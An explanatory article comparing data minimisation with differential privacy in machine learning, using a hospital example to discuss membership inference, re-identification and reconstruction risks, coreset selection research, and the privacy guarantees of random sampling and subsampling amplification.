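# Training on less data compared with differential privacy: what each protects

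## Data minimisation, privacy attacks and formal guarantees

Data minimisation means limiting personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. An organisation can do this by collecting less, by deleting part of what it holds, or by publishing or training on only a subset. Many people expect this to improve privacy because there is less to leak. Differential privacy is a mathematical property of a randomised procedure. It limits how much the procedure's output can depend on any one person's record. Federated learning trains a model using updates that people's devices send to a server in place of their data. Practitioners are often unsure how these methods relate, as Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning.

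Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 patient records with 20 attributes each, including age, sex, postcode, medication, test results and whether the patient has a certain disease. It wants to publish some of this data for outside researchers, or to train a model that predicts the disease in new patients. It may not need all 200,000 values, and the question is what its patients gain if it uses fewer.

### The legal rule and a common inference from it

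Data minimisation is a legal duty in the EU under Article 5(1)(c) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The article ties the amount of data to the purpose, without setting a number of records or describing an attacker, and regulators enforce it that way. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) reports at least 166 fines in the EU for breaching this requirement. One, of 2.75 million euros, went to a tax agency whose model for detecting childcare benefit fraud used applicants' citizenship, when a yes or no on residency would have worked as well.

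Alongside the data minimisation rule, a belief has developed that smaller datasets are safer. GovTech Singapore's *Mitigating Privacy Risks*, a chapter of the Singapore government's guide to AI privacy, advises organisations to remove columns and records that add nothing to a prediction. The stated reason is that having less data to attack reduces "the attack surface for both model memorisation and re-identification". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, likewise holds that the risks to individuals generally grow with the number of data points about each person and the number of people in the dataset.

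The claim is clearly right about records that the hospital never collected or has already destroyed, because no one can steal them. But it also covers patients whose records remain, and neither guide contains an argument for that part. The ICO warns that minimisation techniques do not eliminate other kinds of risk. It also lists too few training examples as a cause of overfitting, in which a model almost memorises particular records and becomes easier to attack.

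### Fewer records, or less in each record

Horizontal minimisation removes whole records. Vertical minimisation removes attributes or makes them coarser, as when the hospital replaces an exact age with a ten-year band. The remaining data is called the subset. Horizontal minimisation needs a selection rule to decide which records to keep. The rule may be a random draw or a computation on the data.

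A dataset of 10,000 patients with 20 attributes each can be cut to 40,000 values by keeping 2,000 full records or by keeping four attributes for every patient. The first cut removes 8,000 people and keeps all 20 attributes for the rest, while the second keeps everyone but puts less of each person's data at risk. In their 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues conclude that horizontal minimisation, which removes records, offers "no privacy protection" to the individuals whose data an organisation has collected. In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues conclude more mildly that removing records lowers the risk across the population but leaves individual privacy exposed. The milder conclusion seems better, since the patients left out do gain some protection.

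Counting values is a poor guide to vertical minimisation too. Staab and colleagues describe a medical attribute with four possible values, the first two of which mean that the patient needs medication. If the hospital merges value one with two and three with four, the record still shows who needs medication, but if it merges one with four and two with three, the record no longer shows this. Both merges reduce four values to two, and a common measure of information loss gives them the same score.

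### Where the data can leak

The hospital's data can leak during collection from patients and devices, from storage, from a dataset the hospital publishes, or from a trained model, whose parameters or answers may reveal information about the training records. If the hospital collects 10,000 records but trains on only 2,000, someone who breaches its database can still steal all 10,000 unless the other 8,000 have been deleted.

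Staab and colleagues note that protecting data at an early stage often protects it at later stages too: data that never leaves a patient's device cannot leak from the hospital's archive. Protection added later does not cover the earlier stages. Differential privacy in its usual, central form is applied late, so the hospital still holds every record in the clear and the guarantee covers only what it releases. Federated learning acts earlier, when data is collected.

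### Four attacks

In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make unusually confident predictions about records they were trained on, and the attacker uses that confidence to identify them. The ICO gives the example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. An attacker who identifies a person's record as part of the training data learns that the person visited one of the hospitals during the period the data covers. That may matter little if the data covers the general population, but if it covers only patients with a particular disease, such as HIV or dementia, the attacker also learns the person's diagnosis. A hospital that minimises its data by keeping only the records of patients with the disease therefore makes membership inference more harmful to those patients.

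Attribute inference recovers a hidden value in a person's record. In an early case cited by the ICO, an attacker who had some demographic information about people in the training data could infer their genetic markers from a model that predicted the right dose of an anticoagulant. Similarly, an employer who knows an employee's age, sex and medication might query the hospital's disease model to work out a test result.

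Re-identification means matching a record without a name to a known person. Suppose the hospital publishes 2,000 records without names. A patient's colleague knows that her record is among them, and knows her age, sex and postcode. If only one record fits, he can read her other 17 attributes from it, and leaving out 8,000 other records does not prevent this.

Reconstruction rebuilds records from published statistics or from a model. Suppose the hospital publishes only tables. For one village, the tables show two patients, a man and a woman, and one case of the disease, with no cases among men. A reader can therefore work out that the woman has the disease and the man does not.

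The US Census Bureau tested a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 census. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and searched for the individual records that could have produced them. For 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify from the published figures alone that every rebuilt record matched the Bureau's confidential file on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Within such blocks, they inferred with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common answer on their block. Guessing the most common answer would be wrong for every one of these people, which counters critics' claim that such inferences are no better than guessing. The Bureau had minimised its release of individual records, publishing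 only a 10% sample with coarse locations, but its tables had no such limits and undid that protection.

### Scoring an attack

An attacker's raw success rate can overstate the privacy risk. If 5% of patients have a disease, an attacker who always guesses "no" is right 95% of the time but has learned nothing. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* therefore recommends scoring attribute inference by its advantage over the base rate.

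*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker can query the model and has to tell which kind of record it received. The attacks studied in the paper compute a score for each record and label the record a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A looser threshold raises both. The AUC summarises the trade-off over all thresholds, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

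Carlini and colleagues argue that averages such as accuracy and AUC hide whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. They compare two hypothetical attacks, both 50.05% accurate. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. In the hospital, the first attack exposes ten patients beyond doubt, and the second is practically useless. Real attacks show the same problem. A simple attack that calls a record a member when the model's error on it is low reached 60% accuracy on a standard image collection, but found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

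False accusations matter so much because non-members usually outnumber members. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 townspeople, 10,000 of whom are in the hospital's training data. An attack that finds 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 10% flags 2,000 patients and 9,000 other people, so any one accusation is probably false. An attack that finds only 5% of members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags 500 patients and 90 other people, so its accusations are reliable enough to act on.

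Even this stricter score can make a system look safer than it is if researchers compute it over a whole dataset. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured the risk for each image separately, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of an image collection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a strong attack identified 4% of members across the collection, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Images with wrong labels or unusual content were the easiest to identify. In the hospital's data, the equivalent would be a patient with a rare combination of attributes.

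Name and shame is a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person is in the data. That person has no privacy, but over the whole dataset the attack's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by at most one divided by the number of records. Anyone can therefore improve the defence's score by adding harmless records.

### Differential privacy

How safe a published dataset is depends on what else attackers know, which nobody can determine from the dataset. Desfontaines's doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* concludes that privacy has to be a property of the procedure that produces an output. No useful procedure can meet the ideal of giving the same output whether or not a given person's record is in the data. Any dataset can be turned into any other by adding and removing records one at a time, so such a procedure would give the same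 output for every dataset. Differential privacy instead limits how much the output can depend on any one person's record.

A randomised procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities in the definition of differential privacy come from the procedure's own random choices, and the definition includes no assumptions about the attacker. The guarantee therefore holds against people with detailed outside information and unlimited computing power, as GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* stresses.

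A survey technique from 1965 shows how a procedure can meet the condition. The hospital asks patients whether they have the disease, and each patient tosses a coin in private. On heads, the patient answers truthfully. On tails, the patient tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A patient with the disease answers yes with probability 75%, and a patient without it with probability 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. No single answer proves whether a patient has the disease, but the hospital can still estimate how many do. If 400 of 1,000 answers are yes, about 500 answers are random, and about 250 of those are yes. That leaves about 150 yes answers among the 500 truthful ones, or 30%. For a published count, the usual method is to add random noise with a spread proportional to 1/ε. DP-SGD applies the same definition to models by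 limiting each record's effect on every training update and adding noise.

When δ is zero, ε limits how much any output can change an attacker's odds that a patient is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing an output equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the output's probability with the patient's record in the data to its probability without it. Differential privacy keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, so at ε = 1 no output can multiply the attacker's odds by more than 2.72. The table converts this bound into the highest belief an attacker can reach.

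| Belief before the release | After, at ε = 0.1 | After, at ε = 1 | After, at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |

The protection fades quickly as ε grows, and the last column would comfort few patients.

The term δ allows rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, treats it as a failure probability and gives one in a million or less as an example of a suitable value. For this hospital, one in 10,000 would be far too loose, because a procedure could then expose each patient outright with that probability, an average of one patient per release.

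A hospital that publishes 2,000 full records under a fixed, non-random selection rule does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. The output contains a selected patient's record with probability 1 if her record is in the data and probability 0 if it is not, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. This is true however many other records the hospital leaves out.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from a person's own record, but not what they can learn from other people's records. If a hospital's data show that a certain drug goes with a disease, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can guess the diagnosis, whether or not that patient was ever in the data. This distinction explains an apparent disagreement between Staab and colleagues, who write that the guarantee does not translate to attribute inference, and Desfontaines, who holds that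 it protects a person's sensitive information as well as their presence in the data. Changing one value in a record amounts to removing the record and adding an altered one, so at ε = 1 and δ = 0 the record can shift the odds between two possible values by a factor of at most e², about 7.4.

### Further processing and repeated releases

An attacker cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee by doing further computation on the output. Any result computed from the output corresponds to some set of original outputs, and the inequality that defines differential privacy already covers every such set. This property, called post-processing, also holds when someone combines the output with an electoral roll or a file that leaks next year. Removing records or attributes brings no comparable assurance, because a new data source may later link a remaining record to a person.

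Repeated releases do weaken the guarantee, by an amount that the hospital can calculate. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for staff healthcare and sees a regularly updated count of employees in cancer treatment. The count goes up on the day a new employee starts. Either number alone looks innocuous, and together they may disclose a diagnosis. Noise in each count blurs the difference, and composition tells the hospital how much protection is left. When two differentially private procedures run independently, the probabilities of their outputs multiply, so the ratios multiply as well:

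e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The ε values add up, so a monthly count at ε = 0.1 has a total ε of 1.2 over a year, which caps the change in an attacker's odds at a factor of 3.3. To keep the yearly total at 0.1, the hospital would need twelve times as much noise in each count. Steinke shows that simple addition is the best general bound when δ is zero, and that allowing a small δ gives a better bound over many releases. A hospital that publishes a new subset every year has no ε values to add, and has to reassess the risk from scratch each time.

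### A guarantee and a measurement

A formal guarantee is a proved bound on what an output can reveal, whatever the attacker knows or tries, while a measurement is the result of running particular attacks. The two can be compared using an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. When δ is zero, differential privacy caps the true-positive rate for each person at e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find a given patient more than 0.27% of the time. Conversely, an attack that finds a record 99.9% of the time at that false-positive rate shows that ε is at least about 6.9. A successful attack proves that a record is exposed, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the record is safe, because a different attack might succeed.

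Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defences that had no formal privacy guarantee. They adapted the attack to each defence, tested it on the most vulnerable records, and concluded that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude. One defence randomised the confidence scores that common attacks rely on but preserved the ranking of the model's predictions. Earlier research had shown that attacks using only the predicted label can still work against this kind of defence. A hospital that trains a model on a subset of its data, runs one standard attack and finds nothing may be underestimating leakage in the same way.

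Claims of a guarantee also need checking. The proof has to cover a person, not just a record. If a patient has five admissions and the hospital treats each as a separate record, noise that gives ε = 1 for one admission gives the patient only the weaker guarantee of ε = 5. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help organisations judge vendors' claims. NIST's announcement gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. Differential privacy does not guarantee this. It limits how far an attacker's odds can move from their starting point, so an attacker who was nearly certain beforehand may stay nearly certain.

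## How much data can be removed, and how much risk stays

The hospital can cut its 200,000 values in many ways, and the selection rule determines which patients stay exposed and how accurate the disease model will be. The simplest rule is to keep 2,000 of the 10,000 patients at random, with each record equally likely to stay. In feature selection, the hospital ranks the 20 attributes by how closely each one tracks the disease and drops the weakest from every record. It can also choose value by value, keeping one patient's blood pressure and another's medication. The random version deletes each value with the same probability. This leaves gaps that the hospital must fill with estimates before many models can use the table.

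### Rules that keep the most useful records

Other rules keep the records expected to help training most. The result is a coreset, a small subset that can replace the full data in training with little loss of accuracy. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main families of these rules. Geometric rules compare records with one another. One of them, herding, adds records so that the subset's average stays close to the average of the whole dataset. Another, k-Center Greedy, chooses records to keep every record in the dataset close to a chosen one. Scoring rules train a model on all the data first and then rank the records by their effect on it. A record scores highly if the model repeatedly gets it right and later wrong again, or if it causes large changes to the model's parameters. Submodular rules give a record less credit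 if the subset already contains similar ones. Gradient matching picks records that together change the model much as the full dataset would.

*GLISTER* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) looks for the subset of training data that produces the model with the fewest errors on a separate validation set, which stands in for new cases. Training a model on every candidate subset would take far too long, so the method estimates the effect of just one training step. It favours records whose updates would reduce the error on the validation set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, training on 10% of the images was six times faster than training on all of them and lowered accuracy by 3%. Training on 50% was 1.5 times faster and lowered accuracy by 0.2%.

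GLISTER picks a new subset from the full training set every 20 epochs (passes over the subset), so a model can learn from far more than a tenth of the photographs over a whole run. These figures therefore don't show that a model can do without the other 90%. Moser and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the accuracy of models trained from scratch on subsets of CIFAR-10, and GLISTER looks much weaker there.

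| Share of images kept | Accuracy, random subset | Accuracy, GLISTER subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| 10% | 75.7% | 66.3% |
| 20% | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Random selection beats GLISTER until the subset reaches about 30% of the images, after which GLISTER leads by less than a point. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scoring rules, all of which did worse than random removal at the largest cuts. Its explanation is that a very small subset needs both easy and hard examples, while scoring rules keep mostly one kind.

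Moser and colleagues warn that outliers can dominate a subset chosen by how much each record affects the model. Aerni and colleagues found that unusual records are also the easiest to identify. A hospital that keeps its hardest records may therefore be keeping those of the patients most exposed to privacy risk.

Choosing records at random requires only a list of record numbers, whereas coreset rules must read the full dataset before discarding any of it. Many of their inventors wanted to save computing time, not to hold less data. Satter, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Pruning DNA Sequence*, cut the data that a DNA model processes in training by up to 96% with little loss of performance. Their method drops a sequence once the model predicts it easily, but by then the model has already trained on it. If the sequences came from patients, this would save a great deal of electricity but would not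 keep any patient's data out of the model.

The hospital could make the selection itself differentially private. *Data Efficient Subset Training with Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a test of this with GLISTER on two image collections. Choosing the records used part of the total ε, which left less for training, so training needed more noise. The limit on ε also made the chosen subset nearly random. A random subset, which uses no ε to choose, gave better models than private GLISTER at every total ε tested, and private training on all the data gave better ones still.

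### How much of the data is superfluous

In the table above, doubling a random subset from 10% to 20% of the images adds 11.4 points of accuracy, while doubling it from 50% to 100% adds only 2.3. Shanmugam, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, use diminishing returns like these to limit data during collection. A hospital could likewise stop collecting records once adding more barely improves accuracy.

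In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure how much data minimization would worsen film recommendations. They took about 2,500 users of a film-rating site and shortened the rating histories of 30% of them. When the system had only seven random ratings from each of these users, with 90% of their histories withheld, the typical error of one common prediction method rose from 0.818 to 0.843 stars on a scale from 0.5 to 5. The error of a second method rose about four times as much. The other 70% of users kept their full histories, and the system learned its general patterns from them. The experiment therefore shows that a service can add new users with little data about them and only a small loss of accuracy, but not that it could run on a tenth of its data.

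The small average loss also hid substantial losses for individual users. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish two readings of "necessary". The first lets an organisation remove data as long as average performance holds up. The second requires performance to hold up for every user, so much less data can be removed. The researchers suspect that the losses allowed by the first reading would fall on minorities, because a system can serve typical users from a few ratings but needs more from people with unusual tastes.

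The same experiment gave an early sign that removing data does little to prevent re-identification. Biega and colleagues computed the smallest number of ratings that would single out a user. The average was 1.55 with up to 100 ratings per person, and 2.02 with only three random ratings per person. With 96% of the history withheld, an attacker therefore needed to know about half a rating more. These figures apply to an attacker who happens to know the most identifying ratings, so an ordinary acquaintance would need more in both cases.

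In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) searched for the smallest history that would preserve a set share of each user's recommendation quality, rather than fixing the number of ratings. They tested two models on two film datasets and a music dataset. At 98% of the original quality, their best searches kept between 49% and 67% of the data for one model and between 16% and 49% for the other, depending on the dataset. Raising the target to 100% meant the first model needed about 98% of the data on every dataset.

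The amount of data that could be removed also varied between people. With the first model and a target of 99%, Netflix users with fewer than 88 films in their history had to keep 78% of them, while users with more than 350 films could drop over half. Even users with equally long histories varied widely, perhaps because some people's tastes are harder to predict. Leysen and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of necessity would be hard to apply, since how much data is necessary depends on partly arbitrary technical choices. Finding that amount is also intrusive, because the search that removed the most data under strict targets starts from a user's complete history. For the longest Netflix histories, this search ran the model about 60,000 times per user.

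### Removing values person by person

The recommender studies dealt mainly with accuracy. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, also attacked the reduced data to see whether the people in it were any safer. They describe the choice of data with a table B, which has one row per person and one column per attribute and marks every value as kept or removed. The task is to

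minimise the number of kept values in B, subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ_full) ≤ α.

J is the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, on the complete original records. θ_full is the model trained on all the values, and θ_B is the model trained only on the kept ones. α is the rise in loss the hospital will accept. Removing a whole record or attribute is a special case in which an entire row or column of B is removed. Every value is either kept or removed, so the formulation doesn't cover coarsening, which Staab and colleagues study.

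Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a dataset of realistic size. The hospital's table would have 2 to the power of 200,000 possible versions, and testing each one requires training a model. Ganesh and colleagues instead fixed the number of values to keep and looked for the table that gave the best model. They then used the results to find how many values they could remove for a given loss of accuracy.

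They compared six selection rules. Three were the simple ones from the start of this section: random removal of records, feature selection, and random removal of single values. The other three were optimisation algorithms:

- Approximating the target utility uses calculus to estimate how much the loss would rise without each value, and keeps the values with the largest effect. The estimate becomes unreliable when the hospital removes a great deal of data.
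- Modelling the target utility trains many models on random selections and compares the average loss with and without each value. It treats every value's effect as independent, which is a poor assumption when attributes are strongly correlated.
- The evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of random tables. In each round it switches a few cells in some tables, combines pairs of others, trains a model on every result and keeps the best. It needs no assumptions about the data but far more computing time.

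The main experiments used 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign and 1,797 images of handwritten digits. On the bank data, the evolutionary algorithm needed only 18.75% of the values to keep the drop in accuracy to 2%, and 6.25% to keep it to 5%. Even simple rules removed a lot of the data. Feature selection did well on the digits because the pixels at the edge of the images are always blank. In a talk of the same title, Ganesh, Tran and colleagues reported that up to 60–70% of the data can be removed in many cases, with accuracy dropping by less than 1–2%. The pattern also held for wine measurements and US census records.

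The team ran the algorithm five times on the bank data, removing 75% of the values each time, and no two runs overlapped by more than 25.51%. If that figure is the share of kept values that two runs have in common, it is hardly more than chance, since two random selections of a quarter of the values would share about 25%. Many different subsets are therefore sufficient, so few individual values are necessary. The hospital could not justify keeping a particular patient's test result on the grounds that the algorithm selected it, because the next run might well discard it.

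It is unclear how far these savings would carry over to a hospital. The team set aside half of each dataset as public data and another quarter for testing attacks, leaving only about 2,800 customers and 450 images for training. The bank model was a logistic regression, which learns little more than one weight per attribute and soon stops improving with more data. A larger model or a rarer outcome could need much more. A small drop in accuracy can also hide serious errors. If 5% of the hospital's 10,000 patients have the disease, a drop of two percentage points means 200 more wrong predictions. If all 200 were missed cases, the model would miss an additional 40% of the patients who have the disease.

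### Re-identification after minimisation

To measure re-identification, Ganesh and colleagues gave the attacker the complete original records and asked which record in the minimised dataset belonged to whom. For each person, the attacker ranks the minimised records by their similarity to the original, ignoring the gaps. The re-identification risk is

RIR = (1/n) × Σ 1/rank_i,

where n is the number of people and rank_i is the place of person i's true record in the attacker's list. If the attacker ranks one patient's record first, another's second and another's tenth, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Pure guessing among 10,000 records would score about 0.001.

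On the digit images, the risk stayed close to 1 under most of the algorithms even when only about 20% of the data was left. An image has so many pixels that a fifth of them are enough to tell it from the others. The risk fell further on the bank data, but there too, removing more data sometimes didn't lower the risk much. Feature selection didn't reduce the risk effectively on either dataset. It keeps the same few attributes for everyone, and a few attributes can be enough to single a person out.

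Random removal of records looked best because risk fell in proportion to the size of the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues count this as good agreement between minimisation and privacy. But the formula averages over everyone in the original dataset, including people whose records were removed. If the hospital keeps the records of 2,000 of its 10,000 patients and the attacker finds every one of them, the score is only about 0.2, even though the risk for each of those 2,000 patients is still 1. The fall in the average comes entirely from the patients left out. The next section covers how random selection affects the risk for a patient who does not know in advance whether the hospital will keep her record.

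Risk also differs among the kept patients, which the average does not show. Ganesh and colleagues expect minimisation to leave minorities more exposed, because it removes mostly the redundant data that resembles the majority. They did not measure this. A patient with a rare combination of attributes could remain easy to find even as the score for the whole dataset improves.

The attack also makes a strong assumption in the other direction, that the attacker already knows everything in a patient's record except her diagnosis. Such an attacker can learn from a match only her diagnosis and the fact that she is in the dataset. The colleague who knows her age, sex and postcode has more to discover but would find the right record less often, particularly if the hospital has removed one of those three values. The near-certain matches on the digits therefore show that the minimised records are still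 distinctive, but not how often a less well-informed attacker would succeed.

### Reconstruction after minimisation

In the reconstruction attack, the attacker has the minimised dataset and tries to fill the gaps. Ganesh and colleagues let the attacker learn from the public half of the data how the attributes vary together, and then estimate each missing value from the ones that remain. A later section explains how such estimates work. The reconstruction risk is

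RCR = (1/n) × Σ e^(−d_i),

where d_i is the distance between person i's original record and the attacker's version, with every attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect copy scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

The risk remained significant on both datasets, even at the smallest sizes. Part of this is a real failure of minimisation, because an attacker can infer some of the removed values from the kept ones. But the score also includes what anyone could guess from general statistics. An attacker who fills in the population average for every attribute would score above zero even if the hospital had destroyed all its records. GovTech Singapore recommends comparing attribute inference results with a base rate, and doing the same here would separate the two parts. Without that comparison, the reconstruction scores probably overstate how much the minimised data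 leaks.

The score can also understate the harm to an individual patient. It treats all attributes alike, so an attacker who recovers a patient's HIV status but gets two trivial yes-or-no attributes wrong scores 0.24. An attacker who gets everything right except the HIV status scores 0.37, although the patient would surely prefer the second attack. Ganesh and colleagues note that weights could give sensitive attributes more influence.

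Lowering the risk of re-identification does not necessarily lower the risk of reconstruction, or vice versa. The digits were easier to protect against reconstruction than the bank records but harder to protect against re-identification, because pixels vary a great deal from image to image, which makes a missing pixel hard to guess and an image easy to recognise. Among the algorithms, approximating the target utility tracked re-identification risk more closely than the other two did on the bank data, but it left a higher reconstruction risk on both datasets. A hospital that tests its minimised data against only one of these attacks could therefore choose an algorithm that protects poorly against the other.

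### Building privacy into the choice

Ganesh and colleagues then tried to repair the selection by giving each attribute a privacy score. They computed

C_ij = B_ij + β × V_j

for every value and removed the values with the lowest C. B_ij is 1 if the original algorithm would keep attribute j of person i and 0 if it would remove it. V_j is the attribute's privacy score, between 0 and 1, and β sets how much privacy counts. Against re-identification, attributes with many different values, such as a postcode, get a low V. Against reconstruction, attributes that correlate strongly with the others get a low V.

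Suppose postcode has a V of 0 and sex a V of 1. At β = 1.5, one patient's postcode that the algorithm would have kept gets a C of 1, while another patient's sex that it would have removed gets a C of 1.5. The hospital now keeps the second patient's sex and removes the first patient's postcode. If β is below 1, no removed value can get a higher C than a kept one, so the privacy scores don't affect which values the hospital removes unless it also changes how much it keeps.

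On the digits, β = 1.5 cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same drop in accuracy. Reconstruction risk fell by less. At β = 3 the trade-off was worse than at 1.5, though still better than with no privacy scores. Gains were similar on the bank data, but not on a US census dataset on employment. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that a more careful search for β would have helped there. A hospital therefore cannot take a value of β from the paper, and has to tune it by running attacks on its own data. The result would be a defence against those particular attacks, with the weakness that Aerni and colleagues found in other defences tested this way. The privacy scores are also the same for everyone, so they don't reflect how much the only patient aged 103 stands out, even if age has few distinct values in the hospital's data.

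In the last experiment, the attacker sees only the trained model. Ganesh and colleagues ran a modern membership inference attack on models trained on minimised digits and measured its AUC. Under some algorithms, the attack grew weaker as the dataset shrank, but again not in proportion to the amount of data removed.

They counted everyone in the original dataset as a member, including people whose values the algorithm had removed. This is reasonable for measuring whether an attacker can tell who was ever in the hospital's files, but it can hide the risk to patients whose records were kept. Suppose the hospital trains on 2,000 of its 10,000 records, and the attack has an AUC of 0.9 for those patients. If the attacker can't distinguish the other 8,000 records from those of strangers, the AUC for them is 0.5. The combined AUC is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is only slightly better than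 chance.

Adding DP-SGD to the minimisation reduced the membership risk further at the same accuracy, especially for the algorithm that models the target utility. But the team used DP-SGD only in the training runs used to decide which values to keep, then trained the final model without it on the exact kept values. The final model therefore has no ε that the hospital could report to its patients, and the reduction in risk was measured against one attack.

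## What publishing a random sample does and does not guarantee

Unlike most of the selection rules in the previous section, a random draw comes with a guarantee that the hospital can calculate, because it is a randomised procedure and the definition of differential privacy applies to it directly. Statistical agencies have relied on such draws for decades. Drechsler and Bailie (2024) explain in *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* that most agencies publish only samples of their census records, because an attacker then can't be sure that a given person is in the file. The agencies usually add other protections.

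Suppose the hospital tosses a weighted coin for each of its 10,000 patients and, with probability p, publishes the patient's full record without the name.

### Why δ equals the sampling rate

Let X be the hospital's data including one particular patient, X′ the same data without her, and S the random draw. With probability 1 − p the coin leaves her out, and the sample then looks exactly like one drawn from X′. For any set O of possible outputs,

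Pr[S(X) ∈ O] = (1 − p) × Pr[S(X′) ∈ O] + p × Pr[S(X′) with her record added ∈ O].

The last probability is at most 1, so

Pr[S(X) ∈ O] ≤ Pr[S(X′) ∈ O] + p.

This is the inequality that defines differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = p. It also holds with X and X′ swapped, as the definition requires, because Pr[S(X) ∈ O] is at least (1 − p) × Pr[S(X′) ∈ O], which is at most p less than Pr[S(X′) ∈ O].

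The hospital can't get a smaller δ by accepting a larger ε. Let O be all the outputs that contain the patient's record, and suppose that nobody else has an identical one. The probability of such an output is p if she is in the data and zero if she isn't, so the inequality becomes

p ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ.

Because e^ε multiplies a probability of zero, δ must be at least p however large ε is. Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, call this kind of guarantee trivial because it holds whatever the hospital does with the records it draws. It therefore also applies to a model trained on the sample. What that means for membership inference is discussed in a later section.

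Sampling at p = 1% has an ε of zero, but it still exposes 100 patients on average. Each patient has a 1% chance that the hospital publishes all 20 of her attributes and a 99% chance that it publishes nothing about her. That 1% is δ, and it is far above even one in 10,000, which is already too loose for this hospital. To reach Li and colleagues' target of one in a million by sampling alone, the hospital would have to publish each record with that probability, and the file would be empty 99% of the time.

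Before the draw, each patient has a 1% risk of having their record published, which is much better than certain publication. After the draw, the file contains the whole records of about 100 patients and nothing from the other 9,900 or so. The patients left out are well protected, even against someone who wants to know whether they were ever treated at the hospital, because failing to find a patient in the file lowers the odds that she is in the hospital's data by only 1%.

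The risk grows if the hospital publishes a fresh 1% sample every year. After ten years, a patient who was in the data throughout has a 9.6% chance of having appeared in at least one sample, so about 960 of the 10,000 would have been exposed.

If a rule always keeps a patient's record, p and δ are both 1 for her. Every procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 1, including one that publishes the entire database. A hospital that keeps the record of every patient with a rare disease and samples the others at 1% therefore gives the patients with the disease no guarantee. Since δ has to cover everyone in the data, the whole release has δ = 1.

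### Sampling before a private procedure

Sampling achieves more when the hospital keeps the sample secret and publishes only the output of a procedure that is already differentially private. This effect is called privacy amplification by subsampling, and Steinke (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a short proof. Let M be a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Let a be the probability that its output falls in O when it runs on a sample without the patient, and b the probability when someone adds her record to that sample. Because M is private, b ≤ e^ε × a + δ. Over the whole process, including the draw, the probability is

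(1 − p) × a + p × b ≤ (1 + p(e^ε − 1)) × a + pδ.

Sampling therefore turns ε into ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ into pδ. The same bound holds when the two datasets being compared are swapped, and Steinke shows that no general formula can improve on it.

| ε of the procedure | ε with a secret 10% sample | ε with a secret 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.91 |
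| 10 | 7.70 | 5.40 |

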